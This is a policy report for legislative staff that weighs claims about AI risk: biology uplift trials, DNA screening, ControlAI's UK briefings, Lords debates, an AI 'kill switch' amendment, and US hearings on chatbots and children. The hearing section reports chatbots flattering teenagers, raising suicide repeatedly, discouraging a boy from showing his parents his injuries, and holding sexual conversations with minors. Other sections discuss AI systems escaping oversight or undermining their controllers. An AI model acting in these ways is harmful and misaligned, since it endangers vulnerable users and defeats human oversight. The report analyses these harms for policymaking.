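| GovAI: AI gives many more science graduates the relevant skills | 0.15% | 1.0% | 6.7 times | 0.85 points |
| Parry and colleagues: a new trial finds fivefold uplift | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 times | 0.4 points |

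The condition in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, that AI match the best virologists, has already been met. Most of the experts had not expected this until after 2030, but o3 did it in April 2025, within months of the survey. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts after that date, and their median estimate of the yearly risk was still 0.3 percent, rather than the 1.5 percent that the earlier survey's experts had given for this condition. After learning the results of the laboratory trial, the 65 who answered again lowered it slightly, to 0.2 percent.

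The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, and both counted accidents as well as attacks. Still, an office that quoted 1.5 percent as the current expert estimate would be wrong. Estimates also varied widely around the median. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference.

Subject experts were not especially good at predicting the trial's results. The virologists' median forecast was that 40 percent of people with AI would complete the core tasks. The experienced forecasters' median was 16 percent, and the actual figure was 5.2 percent. The groups were small, and the differences could be due to chance. But staff often choose witnesses for their subject expertise, and these results give some reason to also ask how accurate a witness's earlier predictions were.

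### How the 2023 warnings have fared

Soice and colleagues concluded prematurely that AI would put pandemic pathogens within reach of people without laboratory training. Their study had no comparison group, and two years later most novices using much better models still could not complete simpler laboratory work.

The laboratory trial showed that the early end of Amodei's forecast was wrong for novices, because AI did not supply everything they were missing. The trial took place almost exactly two years after his testimony, and because the filters were off, it came close to his condition that nobody had put guardrails in place. It provides little evidence about people with scientific training, whom he also had in mind. It also doesn't settle the later end of his forecast, July 2026, because participants used models from the summer of 2025 and much better ones have appeared since.

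He and Casagrande correctly expected AI to make fewer mistakes and provide more of the knowledge that only specialists have. By 2025, AI had outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, sooner than most experts in the forecasting survey had expected.

The published trials show little about how much AI helps a small team with some training, which may be a more realistic threat than a complete beginner. They also leave out most of the other stages of an attack, including getting materials without attracting attention, and no experiment can show how many people would want to attempt one.

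### Three ways to state the claim

An overstated version of the claim is that AI is making it too easy to create biological weapons. A June 2026 news headline used almost those words. If a member repeated it, a hostile witness could describe the laboratory trial, and the member would have no good reply.

The claim that a randomised trial has proved AI doesn't help people make biological weapons understates the possible risk, though industry representatives may find it attractive. The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, it tested only beginners, and the models it used are now out of date.

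An accurate version is that AI can answer difficult virology questions better than most specialists, but the best laboratory trial so far, with models from 2025, found no clear improvement in what beginners could do, and newer models may help more. It is the only one of the three versions that a staffer can defend against both a biologist who doubts the danger and a campaigner who fears it. A member who needs something shorter could say that AI can answer expert questions, but nobody yet knows how much that helps an amateur.

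### The request to screen DNA orders

Jassi Pannu, a doctor and researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made the claim cautiously to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee in December 2025. In *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, Pannu (2025) defined "uplift" and said that some of the information AI provides "could potentially enable" an attack, but gave no date for the danger. The testimony opened with five requests, including authority and money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to assess biological AI models, limits on access to a narrow set of biological data, and a law on gene synthesis.

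Gene synthesis companies make and ship DNA to order, using sequences that customers send. Screening means checking whether the sequence comes from something dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate. Many large companies do this voluntarily, but no federal law requires it.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and former security officials in asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping for nucleic acid synthesis. The Foundation for American Innovation helped to organise their open letter and published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories called the evidence on AI's present effect "genuinely mixed" and wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because governments and scientists had recognised the danger for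 decades.

This wording allowed people who disagreed about AI to sign, including Sayash Kapoor, who had helped write the sceptical review with Peppin. Someone who thinks AI adds nothing can still want sellers to check orders. The request also fits the blocker test, since the anonymous blogger had named access to DNA synthesis as one possible obstacle to building a weapon, and had argued for controlling uranium instead of textbooks.

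Some accounts left out the condition about evidence, as some had left out Amodei's in 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) article in Fortune, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, ran under the headline about AI making it "too easy". That month, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) cited the open letter in a letter to the White House science office, warning that without safeguards malicious actors "could use advances in AI" to develop biological weapons. This is close to what the signatories had written, but the office left out that the evidence was mixed.

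The request had much broader support than a 2024 bill to fund customer checks at DNA companies. That bill listed only one supporter, the Center for AI Policy, while the open letter had 69 signatories, according to NSCEB (2026), the newsletter of the national commission that had played down the risk two years earlier. The newsletter also promoted the letter to its readers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum to national security concerns that both parties share, support from the industry, and biosecurity incidents, but does not list evidence of uplift as a cause.

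Industry support for screening also calls for some caution, because companies that already screen compete with those that save money by not screening, and a law would remove that disadvantage. Hopkins warns that the companies could gain too much influence over the rules. Screening can also fail. Pannu told the House members that researchers had reported using AI to design sequences that screening software missed. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey nonetheless expected screening to help. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus, they put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent, and at 0.4 percent if governments also required screening and AI companies had strong safeguards. The lower estimate covers both measures together, so it doesn't separate out the effect of screening.

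The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy, issued on 5 November 2026, that requires researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded laboratories or individual buyers. The organisation, whose president signed the open letter, wants Congress to close that gap by merging a bipartisan Senate bill with a bipartisan House bill. The signatories had asked for a law in the current session, but by mid-November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was aiming for early in the next Congress.

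## 140 briefings in the UK's parliaments

Laboratory trials can test part of the warning about biological weapons, but no trial can yet test the warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Advocates who take that warning to a legislature therefore have to rely on arguments and expert judgment. The campaign group ControlAI has been taking it to UK lawmakers since 2024. It asks each of them to sign a public statement, so outsiders can count the signatures.

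García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Visitors to Congress usually meet staff, but 126 of these briefings were with members and only 14 with staff alone, so her account is better evidence about legislators than about their staff. MPs made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent. She attended the briefings and knows who signed, but she can't know what members said to colleagues afterwards, and she is describing her own employer's campaign.

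### Experts' names instead of the advocate's

In May 2025, after more than 70 briefings, García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 percent of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staffer told her ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Someone with that experience has little reason to believe a stranger who says that AI could end humanity.

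When García Martínez makes the claim in her own voice, she expects the reply "How so?" She then has to prove it, without any scientific standing, by describing scenarios that sound far-fetched on first hearing. So she quotes the 2023 extinction statement instead and hands over the list of signatories. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Members read down the page, and some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." They then want to know why these people are worried, and she begins her explanation there.

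She explains that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network learns from large amounts of data, and its developers can't learn much by inspecting it. She quotes Dario Amodei's remark that people now understand "maybe" 3 percent of how AI systems work. On loss of control, she again cites other sources, including the 2025 International AI Safety Report and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who called it a catastrophe to avoid "at all costs". She also brings polls and newspaper articles to show that the public cares, and members often ask to keep the articles.

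The signatures persuade a member that the subject deserves a 45-minute meeting. But the list doesn't show how many equally qualified experts would refuse to sign. García Martínez also didn't assign the two openings to members at random, so her comparison of them is an impression from practice.

García Martínez accepts that it is fair to ask whether chief executives are exaggerating to attract investment, but notes that Hinton and Bengio have issued the same warning, and that Hinton left Google to speak about it. García Martínez also points out that current and former employees of AI companies have spoken out, some at the risk of losing millions of dollars in shares.

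Her answers make it unlikely that money explains every signature. The signatories could still be wrong, because sincere experts can overrate the importance of the technology they have spent their careers on.

### "Nobody will add their name"

In its statement, ControlAI says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI but asserts that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful systems.

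The staffers and MPs who first saw the statement all predicted, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez writes that at times she believed them. Yet about one in three of the lawmakers she briefed up to May 2025 signed. In an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, lgonza and a co-author reported that the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 and put the rate at which briefings won new supporters at about 48.5 percent.

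The staffers and MPs were wrong, perhaps because they were thinking of the word "extinction" rather than the sentence it appears in. A signatory only has to assert that eminent people have said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, which anyone can confirm, not that AI could cause extinction. The text's direct assertion is about national security. The evaluation describes the text as "recognising AI extinction risk", which is stronger than its wording. García Martínez was more careful in 2025, when she wrote that signatories had "acknowledged the concern".

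The request at the end also made it easier for some members to sign. Labour had promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs who signed were asking the government to keep the party's promise.

### What the signatures show

The 48.5 percent excludes anyone who already supported the campaign or who signed without a meeting. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings, so briefings probably produced at most about 80 of the 125 signatures, and the rest came in other ways, such as by email. If ControlAI counted in the same way throughout, the success rate rose from about 33 percent in the first 70 meetings to about 60 percent in later meetings.

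García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win because nobody wanted to go first. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters introduced her to colleagues, and members found it easier to join people they trusted. Constituents' emails also helped, though the evaluation attributes only five to ten signatures to them. Her explanation is plausible, but it means the 125 signatures aren't 125 independent judgments of the argument, since some members were probably judging the people who had already signed.

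The success rate also covers only members who met ControlAI. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says the group began by contacting every UK lawmaker without an introduction, but neither account gives the number who ignored or refused the invitation. A member who agrees to spend 45 minutes with a campaigner on AI risk is probably more worried about it than one who doesn't.

According to the evaluation, ControlAI has won over about 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians. That percentage implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two houses at Westminster, but 32 of the 125 signatories sit in the devolved legislatures. The 93 at Westminster are between 6 and 7 percent of that total.

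Signing also carries less political risk for some members than for others. About half of the 93 signatories are peers, who never face an election. Members of the devolved legislatures would probably never vote on the regulation they were asking for. The most informative signatures are those of the 46 or so MPs, about 7 percent of the House of Commons, because voters and party whips can hold the statement against them.

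The evaluators declare a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and was founded by some of ControlAI's staff. ControlAI also provided much of their data and commented on their draft. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Outsiders can check the number of signatories because signing is a public act, but the meetings were private, so they can't check the success rate.

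### Eight other campaigns

The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns, which they chose for variety in method, size and political setting. Two didn't recruit parliamentarians. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors. The Conservative Environment Network and Results UK mainly counted members of parliamentary groups. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group was a set of Conservative MPs who wrote open letters. The three campaigns below are easier to compare with ControlAI. The last column is calculated from the evaluators' figures.

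| Campaign | Support | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians, 192 of them MPs | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge, a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | About 12 months | About 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | About 118 |

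If peers and members of the devolved legislatures are included, ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year and Zero Hour 45, which is why the evaluators place ControlAI at or near the top. Among MPs alone, ControlAI and Zero Hour gained supporters at the same rate, and the other two campaigns grew much faster. The evaluators count from December 2024, although García Martínez dates her first briefings to September.

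The Big Ask needed less commitment from each MP, because MPs supported it by signing an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition. It also had a staff of 120 to 150, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. The People's Pledge began when 61 percent of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI had about three people working on the UK's parliaments, no contacts and an unfamiliar subject. These differences are the best argument for the evaluators' high opinion of ControlAI.

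But a new subject can also be easier to campaign on. The parties had not yet taken sides on superintelligence, and nobody was pressing MPs to keep their names off the list. The comparison also counts signatures, which were ControlAI's goal, but the Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. The evaluators concede that the People's Pledge, which contributed to constitutional change, achieved much more than ControlAI has so far.

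Signatures from backbenchers have little direct effect on what ministers do. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 documented meetings about AI with companies and others who favour it, and about one with ControlAI. In the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. The evaluators note that these meetings differ from briefings for members and do not prove undue influence.

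### How a Lords committee graded the risks

In February 2024, seven months before ControlAI's first briefing, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its own assessment of the dangers, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*. The committee drew on written submissions and on witnesses its members had questioned in public. It warned that some organisations might have an interest in exaggerating the risks or playing them down.

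The committee compared the risks using a scale from the government's National Risk Register, which ranks emergencies by deaths, injuries and economic damage. "Minor" means one to eight deaths, "moderate" means 41 to 200, and "catastrophic" means more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The committee treated existential risk as a separate category.

| Type of risk | Examples | How the committee graded it |
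|---|---|---|
| Near-term security | Cyberattacks, terrorism, child abuse images, disinformation | The most immediate risks over three years, with minor to moderate effects |
| Catastrophic | Release of a biological agent, destructive cyber tools, failure of critical infrastructure | Not likely within three years, but impossible to rule out |
| Existential | People lose control of highly capable AI | Almost certainly not within three years, and highly likely not within ten |

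The near-term grades had the best support, because the committee could look at past cases of these harms. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, for example, hit 30 percent of hospital trusts in England and cost £92 million. Terrorism killed 93 people in England and Wales between 2003 and 2021. Witnesses largely agreed that language models would make such crimes easier rather than create new kinds. Some of the estimates, however, came from interested parties. The head of a firm that fights disinformation thought Russia's material for the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million, and said similar material could now be made for $1,000.

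The committee's sources on catastrophic risk were uneven. Its statement that models could already explain how to engineer dangerous pathogens was based on the 2023 student exercise, which had no comparison group. The committee added that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities. It cited a forum post about a possible breakthrough at OpenAI when discussing more destructive cyber tools. Its reassurance that catastrophes were less likely within three years was based partly on submissions from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

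The committee was most careful where evidence was missing. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told it that there were no agreed warning signs for catastrophic AI risk of the kind that exist for pandemics. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the government's AI Safety Institute to publish a set as an immediate priority. Casper and his colleagues later argued for the same response to missing evidence.

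### Existential risk and the "remote chance"

The committee found the case for existential risk "highly disputed". Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models, though the transcript published by UK Parliament shows that he was making the narrower point that the risk did not call for a national response on the level of nuclear proliferation or climate change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought language models were only a piece of the puzzle because they could not make and carry out long-term plans. But he could not say with certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this.

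The committee also cited surveys in which some respondents gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2035. It mentioned the extinction statement only in a footnote, to support the point that people had compared the possible effects with those of pandemics and nuclear war. So the statement, which García Martínez uses to open briefings, played no part in the committee's estimate of likelihood.

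The committee concluded that there was a "remote chance" of existential risk, which was "almost certain" not to materialise within three years and "highly likely" not to within ten. It did not explain how it got from the testimony to these phrases. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent. Read that way, the conclusion leaves a 10 to 20 percent chance of an existential disaster within a decade, which few people would call remote. The committee probably meant a much lower chance, but a staffer who puts the phrase in a memo can't tell what probability it intended.

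*AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future*, UK Parliament's summary for the public, used looser wording, "A robot apocalypse is not likely," and dropped the ten-year limit. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the peers' debate on the committee's work in November 2024. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, disputed the "remote chance" and cited Hinton. Baroness Stowell, who had chaired the committee, said its overall assessment still looked sound.

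An expert's name was therefore enough for one peer to reject a graded judgment that the committee had spent months reaching. The grades also went out of date quickly, because they described the models of 2023. By January 2026 peers were discussing a cyberattack in which, they said, an AI system had done 80 to 90 percent of the work on its own.

### The Lords debates of January 2026

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a short debate on whether advanced AI would remain controllable. He thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament's debates. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, credited ControlAI's advisers for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight. Others used points from García Martínez's briefings without giving a source. Baroness Foster said AI systems were "grown" rather than built piece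 by piece, and Lord Goldsmith repeated Amodei's 3 percent.

García Martínez wants members to be able to make the argument in their own words, and here they did, but they dropped some of the qualifications. Three weeks later Lord Clement-Jones repeated the 3 percent without Amodei's "maybe". Fairfax asked about a speech by Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, who had spoken of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI. When Fairfax quoted him in the debate, he left out "potential future". Fairfax also recommended the film *Ex Machina*, although McCallum had said that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios".

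Peers could have checked the quotation in a briefing that the House of Lords Library had prepared for the debate. The Library's staff do impartial research for all members, so the briefing is the best evidence here of how legislative staff handle the claim. They quoted McCallum at length, including his remark about Hollywood. They wrote that experts agree AI systems can't yet undermine human control, although some systems have begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities needed. They also reported disagreement about "when, if ever" the risk would become significant.

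The Library's staff also divided loss of control into two kinds. In the passive kind, people stop supervising AI properly because its decisions are too fast or complex, or because they trust it too much. In the active kind, an AI system undermines the people in charge of it. The passive kind is much less speculative, since people already trust machines too much. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench (non-party) peer, made a similar claim in the debate. She said that AI would escape control because people had designed systems in which nobody was responsible, not because it suddenly became clever.

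On 29 January Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Few speakers in Hansard doubted that such AI could be dangerous, and most of the disagreement was about whether a moratorium could work. Lord Tarassenko called it unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones thought it highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Wasil and Green-Lowe had likewise found that staff in Washington who accepted the warning still wanted to know what could pass.

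Lord Markham, a Conservative, used the warning to argue against a moratorium. He accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10 percent. But he thought whoever built superintelligence first would probably "take all", and that North Korea or al-Qaeda could build it in secret if the West stopped. Hunt had proposed an international agreement rather than a one-sided halt, but Markham's point about secrecy applies to both. Wasil had described the same reaction in Washington.

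Some peers doubted the forecast itself. On 8 January the Green peer Baroness Bennett said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI, and that a growing number of experts thought language models alone would never reach it.

Ministers were careful to attribute claims about AI to others. In Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government said on 26 January that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could achieve it. On 3 February Lord Leong, speaking for the government, told peers that "some experts" believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to Hansard. Like the campaign's signatories, he reported an expert opinion without adopting it. No minister committed the government to new legislation in either January debate. Short debates in the Lords don't end in a vote, so no peer had to choose between the arguments.

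### The amendment of March 2026

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. ControlAI had helped to draft the amendment. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 other sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and one independent.

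The clause would let the government make regulations giving a minister "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defines catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and companies could go to the High Court.

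The word "extinction" does not appear in the clause. Like the Lords committee, the drafters described the danger by its effects, so an MP who expects only a severe cyberattack could support the clause along with one who fears the end of humanity. The same approach allowed people who disagree about AI to support screening of DNA orders. Computer Weekly reported the clause as a "kill switch" for AI that threatened lives, essential services or national security.

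Superintelligence appears only near the end of the clause, in a list of possible causes that the government would have to cover in a report every six months. The list includes AI systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upend international stability, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". The clause doesn't define superintelligence, although ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says it does. The wording only places superintelligent AI within a broader group of dangerous systems.

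In May the evaluators called the proposal the first time Parliament had considered binding powers against catastrophic AI risk, although they noted that the House had not yet considered it. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that on 16 June MPs grouped it for debate with many other new clauses. Grouping allows MPs to discuss a clause without necessarily voting on it. The bill then went to the Lords. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that by 14 August Kidron had proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of the bill's definitions, to find out whether the bill covered chatbots.

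## Harm to constituents: the hearings on AI chatbots and children

While British peers were asking whether their country's law covered chatbots, American parents had already gone to court over them. On 16 September 2025 three of these parents testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. They described harm their own children had suffered, and the senators accepted their accounts almost without question.

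### What the parents brought

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), records sworn testimony. Megan Garcia of Florida said her son Sewell Setzer died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play invented characters. Matthew Raine of California said his son Adam died by suicide at 16 after confiding in ChatGPT. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said her son began to harm himself while using Character.AI and was now living in a residential treatment centre. All three families had sued the companies.

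The parents also had messages from the chatbots. Hawley's staff had put some of those sent to Doe's son on posters, including one that discouraged him from showing his parents his injuries. Raine testified that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in six months, six times as often as Adam had. Garcia's lawyers had seen her son's last messages, but she had not, because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

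Two other witnesses tried to show that these families were not alone. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, described tests in which adults posed as teenagers. Meta's chatbot offered appropriate help in only about one in five conversations that contained obvious references to suicide. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association explained why adolescents are especially sensitive to approval, which chatbots give in large amounts.

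No witness disputed any of this. Hawley had invited Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who did not attend or send a representative. NPR's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* reported that OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI all responded that they were redesigning their chatbots to make them safer.

The closest thing to a rebuttal was an earlier statement by an unnamed Meta spokesman, which Senator Marsha Blackburn read out. The spokesman was responding to a Wall Street Journal investigation of sexual conversations between chatbots and minors, and had called the use described there so manufactured that it was "hypothetical". Blackburn answered that "it is not hypothetical when you ruin a kid's life". The spokesman's objection has some force against staged tests, which show what a chatbot can do but not how often children encounter it, though it has none against the messages that the parents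 found on their sons' phones.

### The bills that followed

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act six weeks later with senators from both parties. Parents attended the announcement, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025). They were also present on 30 April 2026, when the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* credits the families' stories for the result and quotes Hawley on a last-minute lobbying campaign by industry.

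The stories probably helped, but the committee was already inclined to agree. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat and former chair, recalled at the hearing that its members had voted unanimously for earlier measures to protect children online.

In March 2026, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced a package called the KIDS Act by 28 votes to 24, with every Democrat opposed (Axios, *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*). The two parties then reached a compromise, which the full House passed on 29 June. In August the Senate Commerce Committee approved several more bills by voice vote.

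| Bill | Main provisions | Stage reached by the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bans AI companions for minors, makes chatbots disclose that they are not human, and creates crimes for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual content or self-harm from minors | Awaiting a vote of the full Senate |
| KIDS Act | A package on children's safety online, partly about chatbots | Through the House |
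| CHATBOT Act | Protective default settings and more oversight by parents | Through the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Limits on manipulative design, advertising and the use of minors' data | Through the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act | Safety rules for toys that contain AI | Through the Senate Commerce Committee |

On 28 August the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a campaign group, was still urging Congress to complete its legislation. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

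These delays have little to do with doubts about the evidence. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) describes a dispute over whether platforms should have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to prevent a list of harms to young users. Blackburn insisted on the duty, the House left it out, and critics said it would violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. In the previous Congress, the Senate passed a bill containing the duty 91 to 3, but the bill died in the House.

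Some bills also lost their strongest provisions as they advanced. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, had told the parents that the quickest remedy was to let victims sue. But the Commerce Committee removed the right to sue from the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) from EPIC, a privacy group that still supported the bill.

California acted sooner. In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. It also lets injured users sue. The law took effect in January 2026. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought it might in effect ban minors from using chatbots. The legislature had passed both bills just before the Senate hearing, so the hearing did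 not lead to them, though Garcia had campaigned for SB 243.

Other states followed. By August 2026 legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, according to Ambrose (2026) in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. The Trump administration wants Congress to override many state AI laws but asked it to spare those that protect children from chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to write the state rules to exempt some key products.

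### Why an office can use this evidence

A staffer can check a story like Garcia's without knowing anything about neural networks. Her son's name, age and date of death are known, and she has described the events in a court filing and under oath. A hostile expert is unlikely to embarrass a member who repeats the story, but might embarrass one who repeats a forecast.

The story also resembles a call the office could get tomorrow. None of the seven senators who attended represented Texas, Florida or California, so none of the three parents was their constituent. Yet Peter Welch told the parents that they spoke "for the parents of Vermont", Katie Britt of Alabama mentioned her own two teenagers, and Hawley spoke as a father of three. Durbin said that when families testify, an issue that was far away comes "close to home". A harm can therefore be relevant to constituents without a victim from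 the district, if voters there could plausibly be in the same position and would expect their member to have an answer.

Staff then need an area of law and a committee that cover the complaint. Senator Richard Blumenthal compared a chatbot to a car with defective brakes, which treats the chatbot as a matter of product liability, the law that holds manufacturers liable for unsafe goods. Companies have argued that a chatbot is a service rather than a product and that its output is protected speech. The judge in Garcia's case had so far rejected the speech argument. Staff lawyers know how to work on a dispute like this, and the Judiciary Committee clearly has jurisdiction over it. Wasil, by contrast, found that warnings about AI in general belonged to no particular committee.

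The remedy is also easy to explain to voters. Asked for one change, Torney said, "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." Blackburn pointed out that the law already keeps children out of strip clubs and stops shops from selling them alcohol. Hawley had asked Doe about her precautions, which addressed opponents' usual objection that supervision is the parents' job. Doe had used screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media.

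### What three families cannot show

The hearing could not establish how often chatbots harm children. Garcia said her case was not rare and that she had spoken to parents across the country, but families with similar experiences naturally seek her out. Torney's polling showed that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, but not how many had been harmed.

That figure also makes it harder to judge whether a chatbot caused a suicide. If chatbots had no effect on suicide, and teenagers who died used them as much as others did, about three in four of those who died would still have used an AI companion. The messages are much better evidence, since they show what a chatbot wrote to a boy who had said he was suicidal, but they cannot show what he would otherwise have done. Raine believes that Adam would be alive if ChatGPT had answered one message differently, and he may be right. Senator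 Amy Klobuchar noted that ChatGPT had also referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times. Prinstein, asked about long-term effects, said that psychologists "need desperately more research".

Like Amodei's forecast, the numbers became less exact as people repeated them. Torney said that three in four teenagers were using AI companions and that 37 percent of parents knew their children used AI. The second figure was about AI in general, but Britt combined the two, saying that three in four children used "this" and only 37 percent of parents were aware. A staffer who copied her version into a memo would be comparing answers to two different questions.

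How much these gaps matter depends on the remedy. For a jury deciding whether one product contributed to one death, the messages may be enough. Requiring a chatbot to state that it is not human is a small burden, so a few well-documented cases can justify it. A ban on AI companions for all minors is harder to justify without knowing how many are harmed and how many benefit. The GUARD Act would also require chatbots to verify every user's age, including adults', and civil liberties groups call its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI companions*. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns of "moral panic" and recommends narrower safeguards against documented harms.

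### Polls and letters about catastrophe

Advocates worried about catastrophic AI risk cannot bring bereaved parents to testify, so they have tried to show congressional offices that voters share their concern. Tristan Williams planned a letter-writing campaign in *Assessing the Potential of Congressional Messaging Campaigns for AIS* (AIS stands for AI safety). He cited polls in which the share of Americans concerned about AI rose from 39 percent in 2018 to 68 percent in 2023, though the two figures came from different pollsters. In other polls he cited, 65 percent supported compulsory safety testing and 24 percent supported a ban on all new AI research.

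A poll like this puts a parent worried about homework and a programmer worried about extinction in the same category. It also gives an office in Nebraska little information about Nebraskans. Local figures can matter more. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave some New Mexico legislators survey results from their own districts, and those legislators voted much more in line with local opinion than colleagues who had not received the results. But that survey was about a specific proposal that was coming to a vote.

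Letters are another way to show concern, and campaigners often cite the Congressional Management Foundation on how few an office needs. According to Williams, as few as 50 emails are enough to influence the legislative agenda. Fuller summaries of the Foundation's survey give a narrower finding, that about 70 percent of offices said fewer than 50 personalised messages would be enough to move an undecided member. The summaries differ on whether that meant taking the requested action or only considering it. Either way, staff were estimating their own office's behaviour.

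Experiments in state legislatures provide firmer evidence. When researchers arranged for constituents to contact randomly chosen legislators about a bill, support for it rose by about 12 percent in Michigan and 20 percent in New Hampshire. Those contacts also concerned a particular bill, and state legislators represent far fewer people than members of Congress, so each message is a larger share of what they hear.

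Personal letters and form messages have different effects because of how offices handle mail. Junior staff sort messages by subject and position and typically report the totals each week. A form message, which an advocacy group writes and a supporter sends with a click, adds one to a total. Form messages may make up as much as 90 percent of the mail. Staff count a letter in the constituent's own words too, but it also shows that the constituent cared enough to write it, and a staffer who finds it moving can pass it straight to the member.

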